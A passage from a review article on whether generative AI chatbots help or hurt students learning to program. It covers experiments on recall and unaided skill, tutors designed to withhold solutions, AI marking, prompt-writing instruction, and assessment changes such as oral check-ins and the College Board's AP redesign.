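| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Score on the questions, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Score on the questions, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Recalled a line of their own code accurately, immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Recalled a line accurately, after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
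| Share of the submitted code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The gap on the ten questions corresponds to an effect size of 0.7 to 0.8, or about 11 marks on the exam with a standard deviation of 15. It appeared as soon as the students finished and hardly changed over two days. So the students with ChatGPT had learned less while they worked, rather than forgetting faster afterward. Both groups rated the later tasks harder than the first, but the students with ChatGPT reported a smaller increase in mental effort.

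The experiment by Bergh and colleagues gives good evidence that students with ChatGPT remembered less of what they had handed in, but much weaker evidence that they had become worse programmers than the others. The ten questions mixed details of the task with general programming concepts, and Bergh and colleagues do not give separate scores for the concepts. Students who typed their own code have an obvious advantage in recalling its details, but an experienced programmer may be unable to quote a line written last week and still easily write a similar one today. The experiment did not test whether students could write a new program without help.

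The averages also combine two different ways of using ChatGPT. Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or the starting code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues did not compare the two groups' recall. If the 14 had done as well on the immediate questions as the students without AI, the 15 would have scored only about 30%.

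Another student asked ChatGPT for hints and questions instead of solutions. The conversation kept repeating itself without progress, and the student ran out of time on the second task. The researchers left this student out of the analysis for not attempting the third.

### Tests of programming without AI

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never programmed in a text-based language. Over seven training sessions, the learners worked through up to 45 tasks on variables, conditions, loops and lists. Half could use OpenAI's Codex to generate code from an English description. Codex could solve 41 of the 45 tasks when given their original text.

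In one of the ten studies in the meta-analysis, learners with Codex got 15% further through the tasks than learners without it, and their scores were 1.8 times as high. The two groups did about equally well on an unaided test right after the training. A week later, the Codex group did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The Codex group may not have fallen behind because, after writing each program, the learners had to change it by hand to do something slightly different. This gave the Codex group regular practice in reading and editing code, and anyone who had generated a program without understanding it would have struggled. The Codex group did as well on these changes as the group without it.

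*Does ChatGPT Help With Introductory Programming?*, by Xue, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment in a first Java course in spring 2023. Students had to design several classes and write the code for them. Of these students, 23 could use ChatGPT-3.5 and other online resources, while 33 could use anything except ChatGPT. The two groups' scores on the closed-book quiz that followed did not differ significantly, but a sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, or 11 marks on the exam used above. Screen recordings did show that students with ChatGPT largely stopped consulting anything else.

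In another experiment, described in *Less stress, better scores, same learning* (2026), Bassner, Lenk-Ostendorf and colleagues had students solve a programming task with no AI, with a tutor called Iris that gives advice but withholds the solution, or with a general chatbot that could write the code. Mayr's *Knowledge Markers* (2026) reports that both groups with AI scored higher on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but did not learn more or understand code better.

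*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, recommends carefully built tutors because unrestricted AI may undermine the struggle that deeper learning requires. That may be right, but *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a review of experiments by Contractor and Reyes (2026), reports that knowledge gains with the tutor were indistinguishable from those with the chatbot.

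Two experiments found clear losses in learning. In one, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had software developers work with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made functions). According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, developers with AI scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 65% for those without. They also saved little time, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the others. The participants could already program, so the result applies to learning a new tool, which is only part of what a beginner has to do.

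Mayr also describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan (2026) in which novices had to find and repair a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which part of a program runs first. Two of the three groups had been able to use an AI assistant, which was switched off before the repair.

| Condition before the repair | Novices who succeeded |
|---|---|
| No AI | 18 of 26 |
| AI available only if they could explain their intentions | 16 of 26 |
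| AI available without restrictions | 6 of 26 |

The gap between 18 and 6 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Requiring an explanation removed most of the gap, even though the novices in that group still had AI. This suggests that the harm came from letting the AI do the thinking as well as the typing. However, the test involved only one kind of bug, which was unusually difficult for novices.

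### Evidence from homework

Experiments of an hour or two may miss effects that build up over a course. Lehmann and colleagues looked for such effects in two Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023, with a total of 113 graduate students. One course had 65 homework questions and the other had 55. The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they had GPT-3.5 answer each question 50 times and measured how closely each student's program matched the most similar of the 50 answers. They then examined whether students whose earlier programs had resembled ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions.

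Students who used ChatGPT had worse results later. That comparison alone could be misleading, because students who are falling behind may turn to ChatGPT for that reason. Lehmann and colleagues therefore also used ChatGPT's outages, which affected whether students could use it but were unrelated to their ability. They still found a significant decline in later results.

The measures of ChatGPT use and learning are both indirect, though. Short, correct programs for the same question often look alike, whoever wrote them. On average, a student's program had a similarity of 0.42 to the closest ChatGPT answer but 0.71 to the closest program by another student (1 would mean identical). The grades came from more homework, on which students could again use ChatGPT and resubmit as often as they liked, and the average grade was 95%. So the decline is a sign that heavy users were learning less, but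 it doesn't show how they would have done on an unaided exam.

Lehmann and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments in which they controlled who had access to a chatbot. Participants could copy and paste to and from the chatbot in only one of them. Access had no significant effect on overall learning in either experiment. But participants who had the chatbot solve exercises covered more topics and understood each one less well, while those who asked it for explanations understood the topics better without covering more of them. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences are more likely to be due to chance.

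### Students who try first and students who paste

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) recorded in more detail how students worked. Of the 318 university students in the study, 81 took a short Python course and the others studied game theory. The Python students had programmed before but did not know Python. They had 40 minutes for the course material, 20 for eight programming problems and 20 for review, and then took a 20-minute exam. Two thirds of them could use GPT-4o until the exam began.

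The researchers sorted these 54 students by their behaviour during the assignment. The largest group, 28 students, asked for final answers without trying first on at least three quarters of the problems. Another 16 tried the problem themselves before asking on at least a quarter of the problems, and five questioned or checked the chatbot's responses. The remaining five never used it. Students who tried first or checked the answers did better on the exam than those without AI, while students who just took answers gained little or nothing.

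Students also relied on the chatbot more when the exercises were harder. On the first two Python problems, a moderate share asked for an answer before making a serious attempt. On most of the later, harder problems, more than 80% did. GPT-4o solved nearly all of the problems, so students rarely had a mistake to find. In the game theory course, where it made more errors, 24 students noticed and corrected some of them. More accurate chatbots may therefore leave beginners with less debugging practice, unless teachers provide it separately.

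Yi and colleagues randomly assigned access to GPT-4o, but students chose how to use it. Those with more prior knowledge were more likely to try the exercises themselves first, and they would probably have done better on the exam anyway. Among the Python students with AI, each step up on a three-level scale of prior knowledge was associated with 2.75 more points on the exam. Adjusting for behaviour reduced this difference to 1.88 points. Behaviour can therefore explain at most about a third of the advantage in Python and about a fifth in game theory, less than the paper's title might suggest. The researchers also excluded 24 Python participants for very low effort or signs of cheating, a large number compared with the 81 who remained.

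The same doubt applies to the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The Decoder reports six patterns of use, three of which were associated with quiz scores between 24% and 39%. Developers who delegated the whole task finished fastest and scored 39%. Contractor and Reyes add that those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better. But developers who are curious enough to ask may also learn more without AI.

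Experiments that influence how people use the same tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments in various subjects, in which some learners received, for example, written guidance or a version of the chatbot that withheld answers. In four of them, steering people towards using AI as a tutor raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, or 2 to 12 marks on the exam used above. The comparison by Bassner's group was one of the two exceptions. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not rise. The way people use a chatbot probably affects how much they learn, although the evidence is stronger outside programming than within it.

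### A case where access to AI raised unaided scores

Contractor and Reyes also ran an experiment at Middlebury College in the United States, and its result was more favourable to AI than those of most programming studies. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain technology, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of the students could use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a short test without any resources. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again unaided.

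Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on the first test, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. After a week, the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. On the exam used above, these effects would be about four and three marks.

Some of the immediate gain may have come from breaking the rules rather than from learning. Students who had been allowed to use AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so the smaller gain on that test is better evidence that students had learned something.

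The results also varied with how students used AI. Of the students who used it, 61% used it only for help such as explanations, 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who had AI do the work handed in first essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of the students without AI. A week later, their unaided essays were slightly worse, and their test scores had gone from 0.29 standard deviations above those of the students without AI to 0.24 below. The students who used AI for explanations were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead on the test. These comparisons fit the idea that producing the work yourself matters, but the 9% were only six or seven people, and the students chose for themselves how to use AI.

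### What could explain the different results

Studies disagree partly because some measure how well students perform with AI and others measure what they learn. Students usually did better on the exercises when they had AI, sometimes by a wide margin. A study that also allows AI in the final test will therefore tend to find a benefit, which may not appear when students are tested without it. This difference cannot explain why AI helped at Middlebury but was associated with weaker recall at UNSW, because both experiments tested students without AI.

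The time students spent working may explain part of that difference. At UNSW, students could stop when they had finished, and those with ChatGPT worked for about a third less time. At Middlebury, both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Students who finish sooner with a chatbot could use the extra time to study, but they have little reason to continue once they have handed in a correct program. Time can't be the whole explanation, though, because the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study worked almost as long with AI as without it and still learned less.

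The kind of work AI took over probably matters more, although none of these experiments tested this directly. The Middlebury tests covered facts and ideas about a topic, which a student could still learn by reading an AI-written essay. In a programming exercise, however, the student is supposed to practise writing the code. A student who lets a chatbot write every loop may learn to recognise loops but gets no practice in writing them.

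This would also explain why some programming students learned as much with AI as without it. Kazemitabaar's learners had to change each program by hand, and the novices in one of Sankaranarayanan's groups had to explain their intentions before they could use AI. Both requirements kept the learners working on the code. Neither experiment proves this explanation, since Kazemitabaar's had no group that used Codex without changing the programs by hand, and Sankaranarayanan's result comes from one bug.

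Prior knowledge may also matter. Among Kazemitabaar's learners, those who had scored higher on an initial test in Scratch, a children's language for building programs from blocks, did significantly better a week after the training if they had used Codex. Lehmann and colleagues found that chatbots helped people with more prior knowledge and harmed those with less. In Yi's experiment, the gains from AI also tended to be larger for students with more prior knowledge, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A student who already understands conditions can judge whether a chatbot's program makes sense and learn from an unfamiliar detail in it. Complete beginners, for whom introductory exercises are meant, are less able to do either.

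Chance must account for some of the disagreement too, because many of the groups had fewer than 30 students. Most of the studies were also short. In seven of the ten in the meta-analysis, students used AI for less than ten weeks, and several of the other experiments lasted a single session. Later programming courses build on earlier ones, so a student who never quite learned to write a loop may get through the first course with a chatbot's help and run into trouble only in the second, where students are expected to know loops already. None of these experiments followed students long enough to show how often that happens.

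## Whether a chatbot can replace programming teaching

People who want chatbots to supplement programming teaching, but not replace it, usually give one of three reasons. The first is that chatbots fail on harder tasks, so students cannot depend on them. The second is that getting a solution does not teach a student to write one. The third is that teachers do much besides solving exercises. They find out what a student has misunderstood, comment on work, mark it and keep students motivated. Better models weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

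### Failure on harder tasks

After ChatGPT solved only 19 of 127 Kattis problems, Dunder and colleagues used this argument to conclude that students could make only limited use of ChatGPT in an introductory course. The argument is now weak for such courses, because current models solve nearly all standard CS1 and CS2 exercises, according to Van Mullem and colleagues, who cite several recent studies. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, reports the same for an upper-level course at Carnegie Mellon University on building software around machine learning models.

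Models still often fail when a request leaves requirements unstated or when a change has to satisfy a project's maintainers. Students will meet such work later, so they have good reason to learn to check what a model writes. But these failures are weak evidence that a chatbot can't teach basic topics such as loops.

Even in 2023, it was doubtful whether a chatbot that could solve programming problems could also teach programming. Teaching a first course doesn't require the skill to win programming contests, and a contest winner may teach it badly. But a teacher does need to get the course's own exercises right, and early chatbots got some of them wrong. Anishka, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Play the Role of a Teaching Assistant*, gave ChatGPT three take-home assignments from a first-year Python course in India. It scored 18 points out of 20 on the first, which covered basic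 algorithms and lists, but only 12.5 out of 16 on the second and 6 out of 10 on the third, which included classes and nested dictionaries. The class averages were 17.7, 14.3 and 7.2.

ChatGPT could not always repair its programs, even after several requests. The researchers therefore advised instructors to use its sample solutions only after an experienced assistant had checked them. If the solutions came from the leading models of late 2026, the assistant would rarely find a wrong answer to this kind of exercise.

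### Getting a solution and learning to write one

The claim that getting a solution is not the same as learning to write one has held up better, because it doesn't depend on how good the model is. On unaided tests, programming students who had used AI did about as well as the others on average, but those who let it do the work tended to do worse. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematics trial in which students with an unrestricted AI tutor later scored 17% lower on unaided tests than students without one.

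However, the claim concerns one way of using a chatbot. A human tutor who dictated the answers would probably be no more helpful. Van Mullem and colleagues cite an experiment in which programming students most often asked for the solution in a single prompt, an approach that was associated with worse results on a later test. Writing part of the code by hand and generating the rest showed more promise.

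Many students don't do the work themselves unless prompted, as the experiment by Yi and colleagues showed. So students need something that gets them to do it, and in principle software could provide that. A chatbot might replace much of a first course for a motivated adult who studies alone. It is much less likely to do so for first-year students facing a deadline.

### Answering students' questions

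Van Mullem and colleagues tested how well models answer students who are stuck. They used 170 questions from an introductory Python course in 2023–24, which students had asked on Dodona, an online platform for learning to program. One student was calculating the distance between two points on the Earth, and the results were always close but wrong. The program contained lines such as

```
math.radians(x1)
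```

This line converts an angle from degrees to radians but does not store the result. The student should have written `x1 = math.radians(x1)`. The question arrived at 11:38 p.m., and an educator explained the mistake three minutes later.

An expert wrote a reference answer to each of the 170 questions, giving hints but no complete solutions. A language model then scored other answers from 0 to 5 by how well they covered the reference's main points. The educators' original answers averaged 2.93, while those by Gemini 3 Flash, one of the cheaper models, averaged 3.34. 18% of Gemini's answers scored below 3, compared with 35% of the educators'. Using Gemini to answer all 1,140 questions from that semester would have cost $5.67.

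Several features of the comparison favour the models. The educators had little time, whereas the researchers tried many versions of the models' prompt on questions from the same course and kept the best. The researchers also checked the scoring model against an expert on 100 answers, all written by models, so the check could not show whether the scoring model undervalues the short replies that busy people write. A short reply may also be all a student needs; the student in the radians example thanked the educator for the quick response.

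Even so, a model that can answer such questions at any hour, about as well as busy teaching staff, can do a substantial part of their job. Because models sometimes invent facts or give away solutions, Van Mullem's group now has an educator edit the model's draft reply on Dodona before the student sees it. The group has not yet measured how this affects accuracy or learning.

All of these students had noticed a problem and described it. A teacher walking around a lab can also spot students who are stuck but don't ask, or whose program works only by luck. The study did not test whether a model could identify such students.

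### Marking

Systems such as Kattis could check programs for correctness long before ChatGPT existed. A chat model would be most useful for marking what test cases miss, such as explanations, style and partly correct answers.

In 2023, ChatGPT was bad at grading programming exams. Saborido-Fernández, Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2024), in *ChatGPT as a Solver and Grader of Programming Exams written in Spanish*, had GPT-3.5 grade five exams from a first-year programming course. The instructor had given them 94%, 74%, 66%, 50% and 38%. ChatGPT gave all five more than 84%, so the student who had failed with 38% would have passed.

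Inability to do the exercises does not fully explain ChatGPT's marking errors. When it took the exam, it earned full marks on a question asking for a C function that calls itself. Yet it badly misjudged the students' answers to that question, even though the prompt told it to work out its own answer first. Five exams are a small sample, but the errors were large and nearly all in the students' favour.

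Newer models are probably better at marking, though the evidence is indirect. The scoring model in the Dodona study gave the same score as the expert for 55% of the answers and came within one point for 92%. However, it had a reference answer, and the researchers had adjusted its instructions using the same 100 answers, so its scores might match a teacher's less closely on new exam answers. An error of one point out of five would also matter a great deal in an exam.

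Teachers have been slow to let AI give feedback or grade. College Board (2026), which runs the Advanced Placement (AP) programme of university-level courses in American high schools, surveyed AP teachers of all subjects. By September 2025, nearly two thirds had used generative AI to create or revise teaching materials, but fewer than one in five had used it to give feedback or grade.

Human marking also has gaps. The Python course in India had 32 teaching assistants, each responsible for 15 to 20 students, who checked whether programs were correct but gave no feedback on code quality. A chatbot's comments on quality would therefore not have replaced any teaching there.

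### Encouragement

The head of the College Board told Education Week (2025) that one danger of AI is "the fantasy that the machine will replace the teacher". In this view, AI may one day lecture and tutor wonderfully, but teachers also encourage students every day and persuade them to attempt work they thought was beyond them.

The same interview gives this view some support. Of the teachers of AP Computer Science Principles, an introductory computing course, 52% come from outside computer science. They teach it after summer training, with exercises supplied for each day. If they teach it well, most of what they contribute must be something other than deep knowledge of programming, which is what a chatbot could most easily add.

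Software can affect motivation too. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, a paper on teaching physics in middle school, cites a study in which AI-generated explanations raised sixth-grade students' interest and their confidence in their own abilities. Persuading a doubtful student to take a programming course, or to return after failing the first exam, takes much more. Researchers would have to follow students for a year or more to compare how well chatbots and teachers do this.

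### An AI tutor that did better than a taught class

The result most favourable to replacement comes from an undergraduate physics course at Harvard. A randomised trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, published in 2025, compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students spend much of the time working on problems. Students with the tutor learned more in less time, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, and reported more engagement and motivation. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, describes the course as already "very, very well taught" in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024).

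This result is evidence against the claim that a class with a teacher is always better. A tutor can explain a loop much as it explains a law of physics, so the result may well carry over to some programming lessons. It is weaker evidence about whole courses, because gains from a lesson do not show whether students would keep working for a semester with no class to attend. A professor had also tailored the tutor to the course, so it depended on a good deal of human teaching.

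The researchers do not propose replacing classes with the tutor. They think its advantage lies in giving students their first substantial introduction to difficult material. If students could learn the basics with it before class, teachers could spend class time on advanced problem solving, projects and group work.

A similar but smaller result comes from programming. Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026), in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, cite a semester-long study of 50 students in an introductory course. Those who used an assistant called CodeTutor got significantly higher final scores, although they worried that it did little for critical thinking. They were still taking a taught course, so CodeTutor supplemented the teaching. Corso (2026), in *Why I Stopped Fighting AI in My Classroom*, likewise describes teaching with AI, recommending it as a "super tutor".

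### Should beginners still write code by hand?

*Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman, 2026) disputes the assumption, common in this debate, that a first course should mainly teach students to write code. It compares an AI agent to a "flaky compiler". Like a compiler, the agent turns a description into a running program, but the description may be ambiguous, and the agent can make mistakes or produce a different program each time.

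Almost anyone can now produce a program that might work, so Fisler and colleagues expect trained people to stand out by being able to vouch for what they build. First courses should therefore teach students to specify what a program must do and to test whether it does. Universities have usually left these topics for later because beginners already had enough trouble writing any code. In the exercise on adding up positive numbers, a student might decide what the program should print for an empty list and write tests for such cases, while the agent writes the loop.

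If Fisler and colleagues are right, it matters less that students who use AI get little practice writing loops. But their proposal doesn't justify having fewer teachers. They expect students to need more computer science, because vouching for a program's speed or security requires understanding both. They also concede that the field lacks a body of knowledge on how to teach software engineering to novices.

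Other teachers want to keep the first course free of AI. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an artificial intelligence course at the University of Washington Bothell in which students must use AI. Yet Pisan bars AI from introductory programming, because students who have it write their first loops miss what the course is meant to teach. This argument assumes that a first course should teach students to write loops, which Fisler and colleagues dispute.

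A better reply is that people may have to write code before they can judge it. A student who has never written a condition may not realise that someone could type `x > 1` by mistake, and so may not think to test a list that contains a 1. In the race-condition experiment described earlier, novices who had worked without AI were far more likely to repair the bug than those who had used it freely, which fits this explanation. But those novices had not taken a course on specification and testing. A fairer trial would teach one group specification and testing with agents, teach another group ordinary programming, and then have both look for faults in unfamiliar code without AI.

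### A tutor that withholds the solution

Some courses supplement teaching with a chatbot designed not to do students' exercises for them. Groher and colleagues built such a tutor for a first-year Python course for business students in Linz, Austria. It appears beside a code editor. When a student asks a question, the system searches the course's slides, examples and assignments for relevant passages and sends them to an OpenAI model, along with the task and the student's code if the student has switched this on. Standing instructions tell the model to give hints and ask guiding questions, avoid complete solutions, and reject requests outside the course.

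In the study, 39 students, 26 of whom had never programmed, used the tutor over four weeks. The researchers sorted 304 of their requests by type. Students most often asked for an explanation of a concept, such as how loops work (61 requests), but the second most common request was for the tutor to write the code (47).

Groher and colleagues conclude that students used the tutor as learning support rather than as a solution generator. That reading is rather generous, since students asked for a solution in almost one request in six, even though the tool was designed to refuse. The researchers also counted only requests sent without the task or code attached, and students who attached them may have asked for different things.

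In a survey, students largely agreed that the tutor avoided complete solutions (an average of 4.2, presumably out of 5). They agreed less that its hints helped them develop new solutions (3.4), and they only slightly preferred it to general chatbots as a learning aid (also 3.4). Groher and colleagues did not measure learning. In Bassner and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, students with a similar tutor, Iris, learned no more than students with a general chatbot.

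Any tutor of this kind also has to compete with ChatGPT. Van Mullem and colleagues warn that students who get wrong answers from a course's own tool may lose trust in it and switch to a general chatbot without such restrictions.

### Teaching students to ask for help

A course can instead teach students to get better help from any chatbot. Xiao and colleagues tested this in autumn 2025 by randomly assigning the 1,024 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to four kinds of instruction. Of these students, 431 completed every stage of the study.

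The instruction covered six elements of a good request for help: the role the chatbot should take, the student's level, the problem, what the student finds difficult, the kinds of answer to avoid and the way the student wants to be taught. For the exercise with the positive numbers, a student might write: "Act as a tutor for a beginner. My program should add up the positive numbers, but for 4, −2, 7 it prints 9. I don't see why the −2 counts. Don't show me any corrected code; ask me one question at a time."

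The researchers scored students' requests by how many of the six elements they contained. Before the instruction, students averaged about 24% of the available points. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, along with the students' final exam scores.

| Instruction | Median time | Gain immediately | Gain after six weeks | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor | 1 minute | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
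| Comics with example requests | 3 minutes | 39 | 15 | 70.8% |
| Choosing each element from three options | 11 minutes | 45 | 17 | 69.1% |
| Choosing each element, then writing it, with automatic feedback | 37 minutes | 51 | 24 | 71.0% |

Students took the six-week test during the final exam, writing a request on paper without AI. Reading a few comics for three minutes still had a visible effect, and the longest exercise had a larger one. But every group received some instruction, so the small gain after the two-sentence reminder could partly have come from the rest of the course or from ordinary practice with chatbots.

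This delayed test measured only whether students could write a request. The final exam is a better measure of whether they learned to program, and the four groups' exam scores did not differ significantly. The largest gap was 3.8 points, between the group given the longest exercise and the group given the reminder. Given the spread of the scores, the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about eight points. The instruction may have helped students learn programming, but the trial does not establish that it did.

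The researchers also did not observe how students used chatbots between the two tests. Students in all four groups reported asking AI for this kind of help more than once a week on average, and those who had seen only the reminder reported it about as often as those who had done the longest exercise. A student who knows how to ask for a hint may still ask for the answer when a deadline is close.

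### More conversations and exams

Some teachers have changed how they assess students. Rane (2026), in *AI Has Not Made Computer Science Assessment Obsolete*, an article for the Computer Science Teachers Association, proposes that students may use AI while learning but must be able to explain, adapt and defend their work independently.

In Kästner's course, students may use AI for everything except written and oral exams. Kästner used to ask for written reflections with nearly every assignment, but a chatbot can now write them. Instead, each student spends 15 minutes after every assignment answering a teaching assistant's questions. The meeting counts for 20% of the assignment's points and is graded pass/fail. Quite a few students fail at first, but they can try again without losing points.

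Each assistant has about 20 students, so one round of meetings takes each assistant five hours, not counting second attempts. In this course, chatbots have increased the demand for human teaching.

Kästner also regrets some of the changes. Research on teaching favours frequent small assignments with feedback over a few important exams, but AI makes them easy to avoid. Students could correct some of their work and resubmit it to regain lost points, but some began to hand in AI-generated work without reading it and look only at the problems the grader found, so resubmissions now carry a 10% penalty. Kästner keeps many of the low-stakes exercises despite this abuse because they help students who want to learn. The courses Kästner took as a student in Germany mostly had optional homework and one final exam, and 50% to 80% of students failed or dropped out.

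Pisan instead removed exams. Grades for the 46 students in the spring 2026 artificial intelligence course came from in-class exercises, weekly projects and a team project. Students could have AI write their code, but they had to write their reflections themselves. Pisan argues that a model can imitate a personal account but cannot honestly give one. But a grader who sees only the text may not be able to tell the difference, so Kästner's conversations seem a safer check.

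Pisan's students seem to have had doubts as well. When groups in the course designed their own assessment policies, most proposed bringing exams back. They also objected, with some reason, to AI-generated teaching materials. Pisan later checked three references in the AI-generated class exercises and found all three faulty. The class endorsed, and Pisan accepted, a rule that the instructor must personally solve any AI-generated problem before assigning it. Pisan makes no claims about how much the students learned.

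### An AI requirement in American schools

The College Board is redesigning AP Computer Science Principles for the 2027–28 school year. The course will cover more AI and end with the AI Create Project, in which students build their own AI application.

*College Board Delivers Another AI Ultimatum* (theodp, 2026), a Slashdot post from November 2026, quotes further details from the College Board's page on the redesign. Schools will have to give every student access to an AI tool approved by their district. The post presents this as an ultimatum to districts that keep AI out of their classrooms. The College Board's existing policy, *Artificial Intelligence Tools*, already permits generative AI in the course, but the new version will require it.

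The redesign also adds written exam questions to check that students understand their projects, so a student who lets AI build the whole application will still have to explain how it works. Kästner's conversations serve the same purpose, but the College Board's written questions don't require a separate meeting with each student. From 2028–29, students must also submit the project in a text-based language, although teachers may continue to use block-based languages such as Scratch in class.

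The College Board does not require AI in every course. In AP Seminar, a course on research and writing, students may use AI while learning but must write their scored essays without it, under supervision. College Board's *Course Changes Overview* announces no similar redesign for AP Computer Science A, which focuses on Java programming.

More than 80% of AP Computer Science Principles teachers said content on generative AI would be useful to their students. But 92% of teachers across all AP subjects worry that AI will leave students too dependent on technology for basic tasks. In September 2025, about a quarter of them worked in a school or district with no policy on generative AI, so some districts may have to approve a tool before deciding what students may do with it.
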